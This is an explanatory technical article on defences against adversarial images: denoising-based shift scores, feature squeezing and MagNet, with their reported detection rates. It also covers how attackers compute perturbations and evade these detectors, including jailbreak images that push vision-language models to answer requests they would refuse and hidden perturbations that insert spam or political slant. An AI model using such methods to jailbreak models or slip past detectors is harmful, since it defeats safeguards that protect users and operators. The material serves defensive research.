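# Detecting adversarial images by denoising them and comparing embeddings before and after

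## Adversarial images and the before-and-after test

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with a small computed change, usually called an adversarial perturbation, that makes a machine-learning model produce the wrong output. A person typically sees nothing wrong with the altered picture, but an image classifier (a model that assigns a label from a fixed list) may mislabel it with high confidence.

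One family of defences treats the perturbation as noise and passes the image through a denoiser. Denoisers range from a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, to a diffusion model, a neural network that generates or cleans images by removing noise step by step. The defence then compares the defended model's internal representations of the image before and after denoising, and flags the image if they differ too much.

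The idea dates from when image classifiers were the main target. It returned with vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, because these models and the agents that run on them process pictures from web pages, emails and social media. Anyone who supplies such a picture can try to steer the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, using hidden perturbations that added a political slant or a spam link to otherwise sensible answers.

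### How an attacker computes the change

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, usually a whole number from 0 to 255. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, a network receives 150,528 of these values. It turns them into a score for every label, and a formula called the loss measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. During training, developers lower the loss by gradient descent. They compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight in the network, and then adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

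An attacker can run the same procedure on the picture. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker computes the gradient for the pixels instead and moves them so that the loss on the correct label goes up. (An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer, which is gradient descent in the ordinary sense.) Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method:

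$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the perturbation. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, so every value gets brighter or darker by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one network misclassified 87% of the images after a single step of this kind.

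According to Goodfellow and colleagues, changes this small matter because they add up. A unit in a network might compute a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, where the weights have average size $m$. If every value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. For the 150,528 values above and an $\varepsilon$ of 1/255, a single step on the brightness scale, that is about $590m$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out; if the weights are all equally large, it typically moves the sum by only about $1.5m$. So an adversarial perturbation is the size of faint noise, but its effect depends on thousands of tiny changes pushing the sum in the same direction. Denoising might therefore work without removing every trace of the perturbation, since a filter may disrupt this alignment.

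Stronger attacks take many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for projected gradient descent (PGD) as the standard one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

At each step the attacker moves every value by a step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. The perturbation budget, which is the largest change the test allows, sets the range. Most tests cap each pixel value separately. With a budget of 8/255, no brightness value may differ from the original by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

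Robust accuracy, the accuracy a model keeps on attacked images, also depends on how hard the attacker tries. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong PGD attack may need thousands of iterations to estimate a model's robustness accurately. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the attack and its budget are reported with it.

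The budget is a convention that real attackers have no reason to follow. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls this kind of restriction highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but defends it on the grounds that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

The same method works on a VLM once the attacker changes the loss. A jailbreak image, for example, has a perturbation that makes a VLM answer requests it would otherwise refuse. *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who chooses a harmful question and a desired answer, then searches for the image that makes the model most likely to give that answer.

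### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Between the pixels and the final answer, a network represents the picture as a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. This list is the embedding. Pictures with similar content tend to get similar embeddings, and the standard way to compare two of them is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The answer is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

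Much of the work on VLMs uses CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder from OpenAI that share an embedding space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. Each of their batches had 32,768 true pairs and therefore more than a billion mismatched ones. CLIP can classify images without further training. It embeds the image and a caption for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a dog", then chooses the caption with the highest similarity to the image.

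This makes CLIP convenient but also easy to attack, because a perturbation only has to turn the image's embedding away from one caption and towards another. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports the effect of a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 on nine datasets. Accuracy falls from 87.4% to 1.0% on pet breeds and from 83.9% to 0.7% on food photographs. It holds up best on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, where it still falls from 85.7% to 14.7%.

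### The shift score

Write $E(x)$ for the embedding of an image $x$, and $D(x)$ for the image after denoising. The general test computes a shift

$$s(x) = 1 - \cos(E(x), E(D(x)))$$

and flags $x$ if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. A shift of 0 means that denoising left the direction of the embedding alone. Individual systems vary the ingredients. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023), for instance, measures the straight-line distance between the two embeddings and flags anything above 0.2. A more recent detector, from Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, averages the cosine similarity over several slight transformations of the image and feeds the result, along with other measurements, to a small classifier.

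The test relies on the assumptions that denoising disturbs the adversarial perturbation more than the image's content and that it barely changes the embeddings of clean images.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an embedding has two numbers. The first measures how strongly the model detects a dog in the picture, and the second how strongly it detects a cat. A clean photograph of a dog has the embedding (0.80, 0.60). Denoising changes it to (0.78, 0.63), a shift of about 0.001. An attacker perturbs the same photograph until its embedding is (0.28, 0.96), where the cat number is much larger than the dog number. Denoising changes this embedding to (0.60, 0.80), a shift of about 0.064. A threshold of 0.02 would flag the perturbed photograph but not the clean one.

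This model still rates the denoised adversarial image as more like a cat than a dog, so the denoiser has not repaired it. But denoising has moved the embedding far enough for the test to detect the attack.

Real embeddings are less obliging. Zhang and colleagues tried the comparison on three open VLMs, using six mild changes to each image: JPEG compression, blurring, colour changes, flips and two kinds of geometric distortion. Only compression and blurring are denoisers in the usual sense. These are the average cosine similarities before and after, so lower numbers mean larger shifts:

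| Model | JPEG, clean images | JPEG, adversarial images | All six changes, clean | All six changes, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.880 | 0.555 | 0.860 | 0.605 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.494 | 0.285 | 0.496 | 0.310 |
| LLaVA | 0.417 | 0.390 | 0.452 | 0.396 |

MiniGPT-4 behaves roughly as the theory requires. In InstructBLIP, clean embeddings move a lot, but adversarial ones move further, so a detector could work with a much higher threshold. Detection requires a gap between the two groups, and small shifts on clean images are the easiest way to get one. LLaVA has almost no gap, and under colour changes the order reverses, with clean images at 0.337 and adversarial ones at 0.407. The choice of denoiser also matters. In MiniGPT-4, blurring lowers the clean images to 0.621, close to the 0.549 of the adversarial ones, presumably because it destroys content along with the perturbation.

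Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added random noise to images, rather than removing it as a denoiser would, and measured how far CLIP's embeddings moved. Surprisingly, when the noise was weak (up to 4/255), the embeddings of adversarial images moved less than those of clean ones. Xing and colleagues named this "false stability" and built a defence that treats an unusually small movement as a warning sign.

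Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, then tested stronger noise and found that the pattern reverses. Adversarial embeddings move less than clean ones under weak noise but much further under strong noise, which also separates the two more clearly. The reversal appeared with uniform and Gaussian noise, with photometric and geometric changes, and at attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They suggest that the attack's optimisation leaves the embedding in a small region away from natural images, and that only strong noise moves it out. If that is right, a shift detector that uses a very gentle denoiser could rank clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones.

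In medical imaging, *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) similarly reports that images altered so that their embeddings match those of different images are significantly more sensitive to Gaussian noise than the originals. Its proposed detector checks whether adding noise changes the predicted label.

Malik and colleagues also found that the gap largely disappears in models that have gone through adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial images during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. The shift seems to be a symptom of fragile models, so the test is most useful for models that nobody has hardened against attack.

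### Thresholds and error rates

Two images are easy to separate, but with more images the scores overlap, and every threshold misclassifies some of them. In another invented set, five clean images have shifts of 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.015 and 0.030, and five adversarial images have shifts of 0.012, 0.025, 0.040, 0.064 and 0.090. A threshold of 0.02 catches four of the five adversarial images, a true positive rate of 80%, and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 catches all five adversarial images but flags two clean ones. Raising it to 0.035 flags no clean images but misses two adversarial ones.

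The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Carlini and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence that rejects inputs should publish one. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarises it in one number, which is the chance that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random clean one. The ten images above form 25 such pairs, and the adversarial image has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

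A detector with a good AUROC can still be unusable, because attacks are rare in most settings. Suppose one upload in a thousand is adversarial, and a detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 uploads, it flags 80 of the 100 adversarial images and 4,995 clean ones, so about 98% of its alarms are false. The AUROC averages over the whole ROC curve, but the part that matters is often at very low false positive rates.

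Developers tend to set the threshold using clean images, which are easy to get, so they don't need examples of the attack. Xu and colleagues choose theirs so that 95% of clean images pass. This fixes the false positive rate at 5% in advance, at least for images like the ones used to set the threshold, but the true positive rate still depends on the attack.

### What to do with the image, and what the attacker knows

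A denoiser can also be used without a detector. This approach, called purification, denoises every input and gives the result to the model, whether or not the input looks suspicious. It needs no threshold and raises no alarms, but the model may lose some accuracy on clean images because they are denoised too. A detector leaves unflagged images unchanged, so it affects clean images only through false alarms, and the effect depends on what the system does after an alarm.

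The two can work together, with mixed results. Xu and colleagues' system refuses to answer when it flags an image. When they instead let the model answer from the denoised version, its usefulness on normal tasks hardly changed, but the defence became far weaker. As with the dog above, a denoiser can expose a perturbation without neutralising it. Malik and colleagues had more success applying an existing defence only to images whose embeddings move a long way under strong noise. They tested this with Xing and colleagues' defence, which alters a suspect image to push its embedding away from where the attacker put it. Across eight datasets, under a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, the average of clean and robust accuracy rose from 65.7% to 71.4%.

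All such numbers depend on what the attacker knows. An oblivious attacker knows the model but not the defence (some papers call this setting grey-box). An adaptive attacker knows both and optimises the image against them together. Carlini and colleagues regard success against oblivious attackers as a bare minimum that doesn't show how a defence will fare later. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even when its design is public. A defender may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each image, but shouldn't count on hiding the method.

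In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, JPEG compression weakened one attack but had little effect on another that was meant to survive such processing. The first attack used perturbations that push MiniGPT-4 towards positive answers about a picture. Its success rate, the share of attacks that produce the output the attacker wants, was 44% with no defence. Compressing the images first cut it to 23%, not far above the 18% of answers that were positive for clean images. The second attack, which puts the change into a patch on the image, succeeded 54% of the time without the defence and 52% with it. The patch is plainly visible, though, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether an attacker could do the same with a perturbation that nobody would notice.

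## Feature squeezing: comparing predictions before and after simple filters

Early detectors of this kind compared a classifier's predictions, not its embeddings, before and after filtering. Two research groups published such detectors in 2017, when the usual target was a network that sorts pictures into ten or a thousand categories. Between them, they tested on MNIST (handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories). The classifiers and attacks of that time are long out of date, so the detection rates below are weak evidence of how well the same filters would work today.

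### A changed label as an alarm

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, treated an adversarial image as the original plus an unknown noise term. Nobody can restore the original exactly without knowing the noise, so they aimed lower, for a filter $T$ whose output the classifier $C$ puts in the same category as the original. The detector raises an alarm whenever

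$$C(x) \neq C(T(x))$$

A label that changes after filtering suggests an attack, because an attacker who wants the perturbation to go unnoticed keeps it small, and a small perturbation often moves the image only just across the boundary into the wrong category. A clean photograph is usually farther from a boundary. For example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled one photograph "zebra" with 99.97% confidence and kept that label when Liang and colleagues greyed, resized, compressed or blurred it. Filtering should therefore change the labels of many adversarial images and leave most clean ones unchanged, which allows detection without the correct label.

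The main filter is quantisation, which splits the brightness range into equal intervals and replaces every value in an interval with the same value. Wider intervals remove more of the noise but also more of the picture, and no single setting suited every image. With two intervals, the filter detected 94% of adversarial digits, and almost every alarm was correct. With six, it detected only 7%. On ImageNet, two intervals also detected 94% of the attacks, but 42% of the alarms came from clean photographs. With six intervals, the filter detected 85% of the attacks, and only 9% of the alarms were false.

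Liang and colleagues therefore set the strength of the filter by the image's entropy, which measures how varied its brightness values are:

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pixels at brightness level $i$. A picture that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. For a colour picture, the entropy is the average over the three channels. The filter uses two intervals for an entropy below 4, four between 4 and 5, and six above 5. Simple pictures get the fewest intervals because an attacker needs a larger perturbation to fool the classifier on them, and a digit is still legible in pure black and white.

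Above 5, the filter also smooths the image by averaging each quantised pixel with its neighbours in a cross seven pixels high and seven wide. It keeps the smoothed value only where that value is closer to the original brightness than the quantised one, which limits blurring.

Liang and colleagues tuned all this on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alone, then tested the detector on FGSM and two stronger attacks: DeepFool, which looks for the shortest route across a category boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses an optimiser to find the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. Against oblivious attackers, the detector flagged 95.0% of 21,673 adversarial images and 2.1% of an equal number of clean ones. But about four-fifths of those images were digits, and for ImageNet alone their counts work out to 91% of adversarial images and 7% of clean ones.

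Larger perturbations were harder to detect. On GoogLeNet, the true positive rate against FGSM fell from 89.6% at a budget of 1/255 to 78.9% at 2/255. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) also describes the method as suitable only for very small perturbations. Some false alarms came from images that were ambiguous before filtering. GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of mixed fruit "pineapple" with less than 20% confidence, and filtering changed the label to "lemon".

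Liang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the filter. They modified the Carlini–Wagner attack to require that the label stay the same after filtering, and it succeeded on 67.4% of 1,000 digits. They presented this as progress, because similar attacks had beaten several earlier detectors almost every time. But a detector that misses two attacks in three is a weak defence, and the defenders' own attack only sets a lower bound on how often other attackers could succeed.

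### Comparing the whole prediction

The better-known method is from *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017). They argued that a picture has far more possible pixel values than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker more ways to alter it. A filter that maps many slightly different pictures to the same one removes some of those options. They used three filters, all standard in image processing.

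Bit-depth reduction also quantises the image. To keep $i$ bits per value, the filter multiplies a brightness between 0 and 1 by $2^i - 1$, rounds to a whole number and divides by $2^i - 1$. With one bit, every pixel becomes black or white. In an image of a digit, a change of 0.3 then has no effect on the filtered value of any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8.

Some attacks change a few pixels drastically. Rounding can't undo these changes, but median smoothing can, because a single outlier in a small window (usually 2 by 2 pixels) rarely becomes the median. Non-local means, the remaining filter, replaces each small patch with the average of similar patches from a wider area. Averaging keeps the edges these patches share and tends to cancel noise that varies between them.

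The detector runs the classifier on the original picture and on each filtered version, and computes

$$s(x) = \max_k \| g(x) - g(T_k(x)) \|_1$$

where $g(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the labels and $T_k$ is one of the filters. The $L_1$ distance adds up the absolute differences label by label. It runs from 0 to 2, and half of it is the share of probability that has moved from some labels to others. Xu, Evans and Qi took the maximum because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, and different filters expose different attacks. The drawback is that the score of a clean image depends on whichever filter damages it most.

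They set the threshold using only clean images, so that at most 5% of them exceed it. In an earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), they picked the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a mix of clean and adversarial images. Liang and colleagues criticised that practice because it requires examples of the attack in advance.

Take an invented classifier with three labels, a detector with two filters and a threshold of 0.30:

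| Picture | Dog | Cat | Fox | $L_1$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph of a dog | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | |
| after bit-depth reduction | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| after median smoothing | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial version | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | |
| after bit-depth reduction | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| after median smoothing | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

The clean photograph scores 0.12 and passes. The adversarial version scores 0.86, and the detector flags it. Its most probable label is "cat" in all three rows, so comparing labels would have missed it. The full list of probabilities shows that median smoothing moved 43% of the probability to other labels.

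Comparing probabilities instead of labels can also avoid false alarms. If filtering changes the prediction for a clean picture from (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) to (0.34, 0.36, 0.30), the label changes but the distance is only 0.04. The mixed fruit picture might have passed a test based on this distance.

How much this helps depends on the threshold. For MNIST it was 0.0029, low enough to catch very slight shifts in probability. For CIFAR-10 it was 1.14 and for ImageNet 1.21, so more than half of the probability had to move before the detector raised an alarm. These thresholds were high because median smoothing harms clean colour photographs. It lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 89.3%, so at least 5.5% of them changed label. To keep false alarms near 5%, the threshold had to be high enough to let some changed labels through. In practice, comparing probabilities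 on colour photographs was therefore not much more sensitive than comparing labels.

### Detection rates

Xu, Evans and Qi tested the detector against eleven attacks, using 100 starting images per dataset and assuming the attacker did not know about the detector. The basic iterative method in the table is FGSM repeated in small steps.

| Dataset | All attacks | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Carlini–Wagner attacks | Clean images flagged |
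|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 100% | 97.9% | 91–100% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 20.8% | 55.0% | 98–100% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 43.4% | 64.4% | 92–100% | 8.3% |

On colour photographs, the detector did best against the most sophisticated attacks and worst against the oldest and simplest one. Xu, Evans and Qi suspected that this was because the simple attacks make larger changes. The Carlini–Wagner attacks minimise the perturbation, so they tend to stop just across the decision boundary, where a light filter can undo them. Xu, Evans and Qi's earlier note had already pointed out that the same property made these attacks both effective and easy to filter out. An attacker could therefore weaken the detector by pushing the image further past the boundary.

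Detection also depends on the classifier. In the same note, median smoothing alone flagged 95% of Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10, but also 20% of clean ones. That classifier was right only 78% of the time, and its predictions on many clean images were unstable.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) retested feature squeezing along with seven other detectors, again with oblivious attackers. At a false positive rate of about 5%, feature squeezing flagged on average 94.6% of the adversarial images on MNIST, 43.9% on CIFAR-10, 35.1% on street-view house numbers and 28.6% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 classifier differed from the original one, but the filter types were the same.

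PGD evaded the detector most effectively. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 5.1% of clean images, 8.2% of PGD images at a budget of 8/255, and 0.2% of PGD images at 16/255. At the larger budget, it was about 25 times as likely to flag a clean image as an adversarial one. This resembles the "false stability" that Xing and colleagues later found in CLIP.

Better filters helped a little with the simple attacks. Gao (2020), in *Improved Detection of Adversarial Images Using Deep Neural Networks*, compared only the five most probable labels and used a Wiener filter, which is designed to minimise the average squared error of the cleaned image. This method detected 66% of the FGSM images and 68% of the basic iterative method images from Xu, Evans and Qi's ImageNet attacks, against 44% and 59% for feature squeezing. Gao did not report a false positive rate, so the gain is hard to judge.

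### What the probabilities leave out

These detectors are weak partly because they compare only probabilities or labels, which can stay the same when the embedding changes. In a typical classifier, the last layer turns the embedding into one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the embedding has 512 numbers and there are ten labels, the embedding can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any score. Comparing probabilities misses that movement, and comparing labels also discards nearly all the information in the probabilities.

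Softmax also flattens large differences between logits. Suppose there are two labels and the wrong one's logit is higher by 15. If filtering cuts this gap to 8, the probability of the wrong label falls only from 0.9999997 to 0.9997. The $L_1$ distance between the two predictions is about 0.0007, below even the strict MNIST threshold, although the filter has removed almost half of the gap.

The 2021 retest offers some indirect support for examining the network's internal layers as well as its final probabilities. One of the other detectors it tested monitors activity in every layer, and it flagged all of the PGD images on CIFAR-10 at both budgets, with a false positive rate of 10%. The attack therefore left traces inside the network that did not show up in the final probabilities. However, this detector doesn't filter the image, so the result doesn't directly test comparing embeddings before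 and after filtering.

Feature squeezing is harder to apply to vision-language models because they answer in free text and have no fixed list of labels to compare. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses it as a baseline, but measures how much the model's score against the correct answers changes after filtering. A deployed detector can't do this because it doesn't have the correct answers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far avoid the problem by measuring how similar an image is to a fixed set of general text prompts, and how much those similarities shift when the image changes slightly.

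### Raising the strength of the attack

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested attacks that push an image further past the decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting, $\kappa$, for how far the wrong label's score must exceed every other label's. Xu, Evans and Qi had used $\kappa = 10$. Sharma and Chen raised it while keeping the same classifiers, filters and thresholds, and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled both the classifier and the detector.

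On 100 CIFAR-10 images, with any wrong label allowed, the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate rose from 32% at a $\kappa$ of 10 to 78% at 30, 96% at 50 and 100% at 70. On MNIST it rose from 0% at 10 to 87% at 40. A variant called EAD also penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to concentrate the perturbation in fewer pixels. EAD did better at low $\kappa$, reaching 80% on MNIST at a $\kappa$ of 20, compared with 15% for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

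These attacks are computed without the filters. An attacker who didn't know about the defence but happened to choose a high setting would have evaded it, which is a more basic failure than being evaded by someone who has studied the defence.

This requires larger perturbations. Sharma and Chen measured them by $L_2$ distortion, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the distortion grew from 0.27 at a $\kappa$ of 10 to 1.42 at a $\kappa$ of 50. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, 1.42 is about 6.5/255 per value, still a modest change. The basic iterative method also succeeded every time on both datasets when given a larger budget, about 18/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 of the whole brightness range on MNIST, where the digits were visibly distorted.

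### An attacker who knows the filters

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues had already attacked feature squeezing with full knowledge of how it worked. They wanted to test whether several weak defences add up to a strong one, and feature squeezing suited this test because its filters were chosen to cover each other's weaknesses.

The attack by He and colleagues minimises the $L_2$ distortion plus a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. They could optimise through median smoothing by treating the filter as one more layer of the network. Bit-depth reduction is harder to optimise through because rounding hides the effect of small changes, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the optimiser no direction. They therefore ran the optimiser without rounding, checked after each step whether the rounded image also fooled the classifier, and repeated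 the search from many random starting points.

For the full detector, they optimised against the classifier's predictions on the original and the smoothed picture together. They kept only results with an $L_1$ score below 0.3076, the threshold that Xu, Evans and Qi were using for MNIST at the time. The attack succeeded on every image in all the cases below, so the useful comparison is the average distortion it needed:

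| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Bit-depth reduction (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing (3 by 3 for MNIST, 2 by 2 for CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Detector with both kinds of filter | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Median smoothing gave no protection. On MNIST, fooling the combined detector required changes 23% larger than fooling bit-depth reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector appeared easier to fool than bit-depth reduction alone, probably because the search against bit-depth reduction had not found the smallest possible changes. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images had an average $L_1$ score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals, so by the detector's measure they were more normal on average than the originals.

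Xu, Evans and Qi replied in the 2018 version of their paper by running He and colleagues' code against their newer MNIST detector, whose threshold of 0.0029 is about a hundred times stricter. The success rate fell from 100% to 68% for attacks that accept any wrong label, and to 24% for attacks that aim for the least likely label. They also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit and often produced digits that looked suspicious or unreadable. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 of the brightness range, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate dropped to 1% or less.

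Their other countermeasure was randomness. With one bit per pixel, the filter normally turns everything above 0.5 white. Drawing that cutoff at random around 0.5 reduced the success rate of attacks aiming for any wrong label from 68% to 17%. Optimising the attack against three different cutoffs at once raised it to about 47%, though with even larger distortions.

The objection about visibility partly holds for digits. A distortion of 4.76, spread evenly, changes every pixel by 17% of the brightness range. But digits also suit this defence unusually well, because most of their pixels are close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 can't push those across a cutoff at 0.5. Xu, Evans and Qi also clipped the attack's changes to fit the limit, and an attack that took the limit into account from the start might have done better.

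Their reply did not cover colour photographs, because they had no version of the non-local means filter that the attack could optimise through. The CIFAR-10 attack by He and colleagues had targeted a detector without that filter. The attack's average distortion was 0.601, or less than 3/255 per value, which is too small to notice. The thresholds for colour photographs were hundreds of times looser than the one for digits.

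Later in 2018, *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* took a similar approach with an attack that had to fool both a classifier and the maps showing which parts of a picture influenced its decision. Feature squeezing detected the basic version about as easily as ordinary PGD. Adding a loss term for the gap between the predictions on the original and filtered pictures significantly lowered the detection rate, and the attack still fooled the maps about as well.

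## MagNet and the feature-guided denoiser: learning what to remove

A median filter applies the same operation to every image. On colour photographs, it changed the classifier's labels for so many clean images that feature squeezing needed a very loose threshold. In the same year, two groups trained neural networks to do the filtering instead. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained theirs to reproduce clean images. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained theirs to undo known attacks. They found that a denoiser can remove most of a perturbation from the pixels without making the classifier any more accurate.

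### A model of clean images

MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network that encodes a picture and then reconstructs it from the encoding. The network is trained only on clean images, to minimise the average squared difference between input and output. Meng and Chen assumed that natural pictures occupy a thin region, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel grids, and that adversarial images mostly lie off it. If so, the autoencoder should reproduce natural pictures well and other pictures badly, and the defender needs no examples of attacks to train it.

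The simplest detector measures the reconstruction error

$$E(x) = \| x - A(x) \|_p$$

where $A$ is the autoencoder and $p$ is 1 or 2, for the $L_1$ or the $L_2$ distance. The $L_2$ distance gives more weight to large differences. Meng and Chen set the threshold on clean images, so that each detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of them on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

A very small perturbation barely affects this error, so for CIFAR-10 they added a detector that runs the classifier on the picture and on its reconstruction and compares the probabilities. This is feature squeezing with a trained network as the filter. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

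$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two lists of probabilities and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_i P_i \log (P_i / M_i)$. It is 0 when the lists are identical and grows as they diverge.

To counter the flattening effect of softmax, Meng and Chen divided every logit by a "temperature" $T$ before applying it. In the earlier example, filtering cut the gap between two logits from 15 to 8 but hardly changed the probabilities. At a temperature of 10, the same cut lowers the wrong label's probability from 0.82 to 0.69, which a detector can easily pick up. MagNet used one detector with $T = 10$ and another with $T = 40$, each set to flag at most 1% of clean images.

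If any detector flags an image, MagNet rejects it. Otherwise, MagNet gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original. Meng and Chen call this part the reformer, and it is a form of purification as defined above. It is meant for images with perturbations too small to detect, which the autoencoder should be able to move back towards the manifold.

### What MagNet achieved

Meng and Chen first tested oblivious attackers, who knew the classifier but not MagNet. These are the accuracies for the stronger attacks:

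| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest $L_2$ distortion | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest change per value | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, fewest pixels changed | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 77.5% |

"Accuracy" here counts adversarial images that MagNet rejects as well as those it classifies correctly. That is why MagNet could score 100% against the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, even though its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was only 86.8%. Without MagNet, the classifier got 90.6% of the clean images right, so MagNet lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. On MNIST, the drop was 0.3 points.

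Some of the other tests were very easy. On MNIST, the larger of the two fast-gradient attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.01 of the brightness range, and the undefended classifier still got 91.1% of the attacked images right.

More impressively, MagNet held up as Meng and Chen raised $\kappa$, the setting that pushes an image further past the decision boundary and that was later used to defeat feature squeezing. Its accuracy stayed above 99% on MNIST with $\kappa$ up to 40, and above 80% on CIFAR-10 with $\kappa$ up to 100. On CIFAR-10, the reformer handled most images at low $\kappa$, where perturbations are small. At high $\kappa$ the reformer failed, but the detectors caught the larger perturbations. Accuracy dipped at intermediate values, where neither worked at its best.

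This strength depends on the kind of attack. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed that attacks which minimise the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels easily get past MagNet on both datasets, even when the attacker doesn't know MagNet is there.

### Choosing an autoencoder at random

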